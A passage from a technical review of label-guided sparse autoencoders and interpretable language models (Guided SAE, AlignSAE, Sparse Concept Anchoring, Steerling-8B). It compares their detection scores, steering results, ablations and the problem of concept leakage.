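1. Find the latent that best detects the concept and record its accuracy, $a_0$.
2. Remove that latent and record the accuracy of the best one left, $a_1$.
3. Return to the full set of latents, let the classifier use more and more of them, and record the average gain in accuracy over $a_0$, called $g$.

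$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0 \cdot \frac{2(a_0 - a_1) + (1 - g)}{2}$$

The score is 1 if one latent detects the concept perfectly and the others contain no information about it. A code with no information about the concept would score 0.25, because no other latent improves on the best one, even though the best one is useless.

| | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the best latent | 0.70 | 0.86 |
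| FMS, toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| FMS, Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| FMS, personal data | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| FMS, average | 0.27 | 0.52 |

For each of the 26 concepts, the best latent in the Guided SAE was the one reserved for that concept. The ordinary SAE needed an average of 41 latents to match the Guided SAE's accuracy. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity improved least because it combines several concepts, such as hate speech and profanity.

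Guiding gives a concept a good latent of its own, but the other latents still contain the concept. The published scores imply that removing the reserved latent lowers the best accuracy from 0.86 to about 0.71, which is no worse than the best latent in the ordinary SAE. Neither the FMS nor the F1 score can reveal other things a latent responds to if they are missing from the test data.

The Guided SAE improved steering modestly. The success rate is the average of a classifier's rating for the concept and a language model's rating for fluency. For reducing toxicity, the success rate was 0.98 with the Guided SAE, 0.95 with the ordinary SAE, 0.97 with a steering vector computed from labelled examples, and 0.89 without steering. The advantage was larger for Shakespearean style, where the Guided SAE scored 0.72, the ordinary SAE 0.64 and the steering vector 0.66.

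### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the SAE without labels first and added labels later. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer questions about 1,000 invented people, froze it and attached an SAE to one layer. Each question was about one of six relations, such as birth date, university or employer. The SAE had six reserved latents, called slots, and 10,000 free ones.

The first phase uses only reconstruction error and an L1 penalty. The second adds three terms, which require the relation and the correct answer for every question:

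- The binding loss makes the slot for the question's relation more active than the other slots.
- The decorrelation penalty reduces the correlation between the slots and the free latents.
- The answer loss trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the slots alone.

Skipping the unsupervised first phase hardly changed how well the slots matched the relations, but it raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the L1 term about 13 times as large. This phase seems to matter mainly for the free latents.

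In layer 6, the correct slot was the most active on every ordinary test question and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. To test whether the slots control the model's answer, the researchers added the decoder direction of a different slot while the model answered. For example, when the model was asked for someone's birth date, adding the "university" direction made it name that person's university.

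At the best strength, these swaps produced exactly the right answer 84.7% of the time, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 94.8%). Most failures named the wrong item of the right kind, such as the wrong university. Success fell to 23% at five times the best strength.

They then tried questions that combine two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots again matched the relations perfectly, and swaps succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. The swaps also worked better than those using a linear probe's directions, even though the probe identified the relation almost perfectly. This is evidence that binding a latent to a relation can do more than train a detector for it, but it comes from one small model and templated questions.

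### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, need far fewer labels. "Sparse" here refers to the labels, and there is no L1 penalty or limit on active latents. They tested the method on a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five latents and reconstructs them. Training has three main parts:

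1. It rescales every code to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. It penalises codes that nearly coincide, using the 100th power of their cosine similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 adds almost nothing.
3. It pulls the codes of labelled examples towards a chosen direction $v$ by adding $1 - z \cdot v$ to the loss. If red's direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), a labelled example with the code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) adds 0.4.

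About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label "red". The four-latent version also used about 108 labels for vibrant colours, which helped arrange the hues in a wheel but weren't needed to control red.

The researchers tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the red component from the code while the model runs. Weight removal permanently zeroes the weights to and from red's latent, after which the model rescales the remaining code to length 1. The table shows how much each method raised the reconstruction error for fully saturated red, its opposite (cyan), and five other colours.

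| Training | Method | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only | Weight removal | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | Weight removal | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

You would expect an error of about 0.33 if the model replaced red with a random colour, so weight removal worked in both cases. But with attraction alone, it also destroyed cyan. The labels had put red on the first latent but hadn't reserved it for red, and cyan had come to depend on it too. Suppression left cyan intact, presumably because it only acted on codes that pointed towards red.

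The remedy is an extra term, requiring no further labels, that pushes all examples away from red's latent. The push is strong at first and then weaker, so that the pull on the labelled examples outweighs it. Fraser and Wielopolski report that, with this term, similarity to red explained 98% of the variation in error after weight removal, compared with 37% without the term.

For each design, these figures come from one model selected from 60 training runs. Across all 60 runs with repulsion, the average was 86%, and results varied considerably. Colours are an unusually easy case, because three numbers describe each one and people agree on how similar two colours are. In a language model, the labels would be less clear, and a residual connection might let the concept bypass the anchored latent.

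### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the largest attempt of this kind, in which the company trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The model learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

Just before the output layer, the model splits its hidden state $h$ into three parts:

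$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 known concepts, which have labels. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum for about three times as many discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. A penalty discourages overlap between the known and discovered parts.

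There was too much text to label by hand, so Guide Labs trained a separate model to label about 11 billion passages. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept is active on at least one token. If the concept's probabilities on three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.92.

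The path from the concepts to the output is linear. If $W_y$ is the output layer's weight vector for token $y$, the token's score is exactly

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

If a concept has a value of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with $W_y$, the concept adds 1.2 to the score. Setting its value to zero while leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 1.2.

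Sparsity has a smaller role than in an SAE. There is no L1 penalty, and pretraining uses all the concepts. A final training stage keeps only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones for each token, which makes an explanation short enough to read. The labels give the known concepts their meanings, but the discovered concepts still need the same checks as the units of a sparse language model trained without labels.

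Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It scores 46.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 8.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. The concept layer contains about 4% of the parameters.

Steering needed special training. After pretraining, Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts, rating each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

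| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering produced more of the concept but worse text than prompting, and about a third of the concepts didn't activate at any strength. Training had not included injected concepts, so the researchers added short phases that injected concepts, rewarded the model for activating them, and made characteristic words more likely. These phases needed labels for individual tokens. In a trial run, they raised the overall score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results about the same. Prompting scored 1.16, but on an earlier checkpoint, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

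Suppressing the concept for publishing also unexpectedly made some unrelated words, such as "problem", more likely, because the concept lowers their scores and subtracting it raised them. Guide Labs fixed this by subtracting the concept only from the scores it raises.

All these results come from the model's maker, which also wrote the concept library and chose the tests. The most persuasive result compares each known concept with the words its direction promotes. A language model rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average, and the average was already 3.73 before the steering phases began to train this link directly.

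### Whether a matching label is enough

A latent can match its label and still carry other information, which is called concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" latent that also holds information about gender. Suppose its value is 0.90 on texts about women's sport and 0.99 on texts about men's. The label loss is then 0.11 for the women's texts and 0.01 for the men's. This extra loss is small compared with the benefit if the difference helps the model choose between "she" and "he".

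Steerling's training counters leakage by replacing the predicted concept values with the labels, which contain no extra information. It does this every time at first and half the time by the end of pretraining, but the final stage phases it out, so the pressure towards leakage returns. In AlignSAE, the answer loss requires extra information, because predicting the answer from six slots is only possible if the "university" slot indicates which university the question is about, as well as that it is about one.

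The opposite failure is a latent that matches its label but doesn't drive the output. Yang and colleagues produced this failure by leaving out parts of the second training phase:

| Training | Right slot on unfamiliar wording | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No binding loss | 17% (chance) | 5% | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation penalty | 69% | 5% | 10 |
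| No answer loss | 17% (chance) | 72% | 100 |

Without the decorrelation penalty, the slots still matched the relations well, but swapping them almost never worked, probably because the free latents also carried the relation and left little of it in the slots' directions. Without the answer loss, the slots no longer matched the relations, yet most swaps worked at a very high strength. How accurately the slots match the labels is therefore a poor guide to whether swapping them will work.

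One way to address this problem is to use a linear path to the output, which makes each concept's direct contribution to a token's score exact. This can't rule out leakage, however. Guide Labs acknowledges that the "sports" latent's contribution would be exact even if the latent also encoded gender and its label didn't mention it.

The path also forces less information through the concepts than it seems to. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, in which everything had to pass through the concepts. In Steerling, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the residual carries whatever the concepts miss. The model is discouraged from using the residual only by training, which randomly drops parts of it.

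Guide Labs kept the residual because the model performed much worse without it. By its measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the score, but this figure combines known (labelled) and discovered concepts, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the labelled ones.

Ablation gives more direct evidence. If removing a latent damages other factors, as it did with cyan, the latent wasn't exclusive to its factor. If the factor survives, other latents carry it too, as the accuracy of 0.71 suggests for Guided SAEs. The five-latent colour model passed both tests. Ablation can still miss leakage of a closely related factor, because the damage would look like part of the intended effect. A better check for the "sports" latent would be to test whether its value predicts gender within texts about sport.

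When labels shape an SAE attached to a model, the original model may not use the same units. Yang and colleagues accept that their training produced the one-to-one slots, which may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. Steerling avoids this problem because its concepts are part of the model.

### When labels are worth the cost

Labels make most sense when someone can name a few factors in advance, such as toxic language or personal data, and needs to control or remove them. The labels also need to be specific, because one latent for a broad concept like toxicity may work less well than several latents for narrower concepts. An ordinary probe is still better if the goal is only to detect a factor.

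The amount of labelled data ranges from 83 colours to billions of automatically labelled passages. Some labelling is hard to avoid, because Härle and colleagues point out that finding the right latent in an ordinary SAE also takes labelled examples. For a factor that already has a reliable latent, training a new SAE would add little.

Training without labels is better for open-ended discovery. If the goal is also to fix what some latents stand for, a few latents can be reserved for labelled factors and many others left free. This requires a decorrelation or repulsion term to keep the labelled factors out of the free latents and other factors out of the reserved ones.
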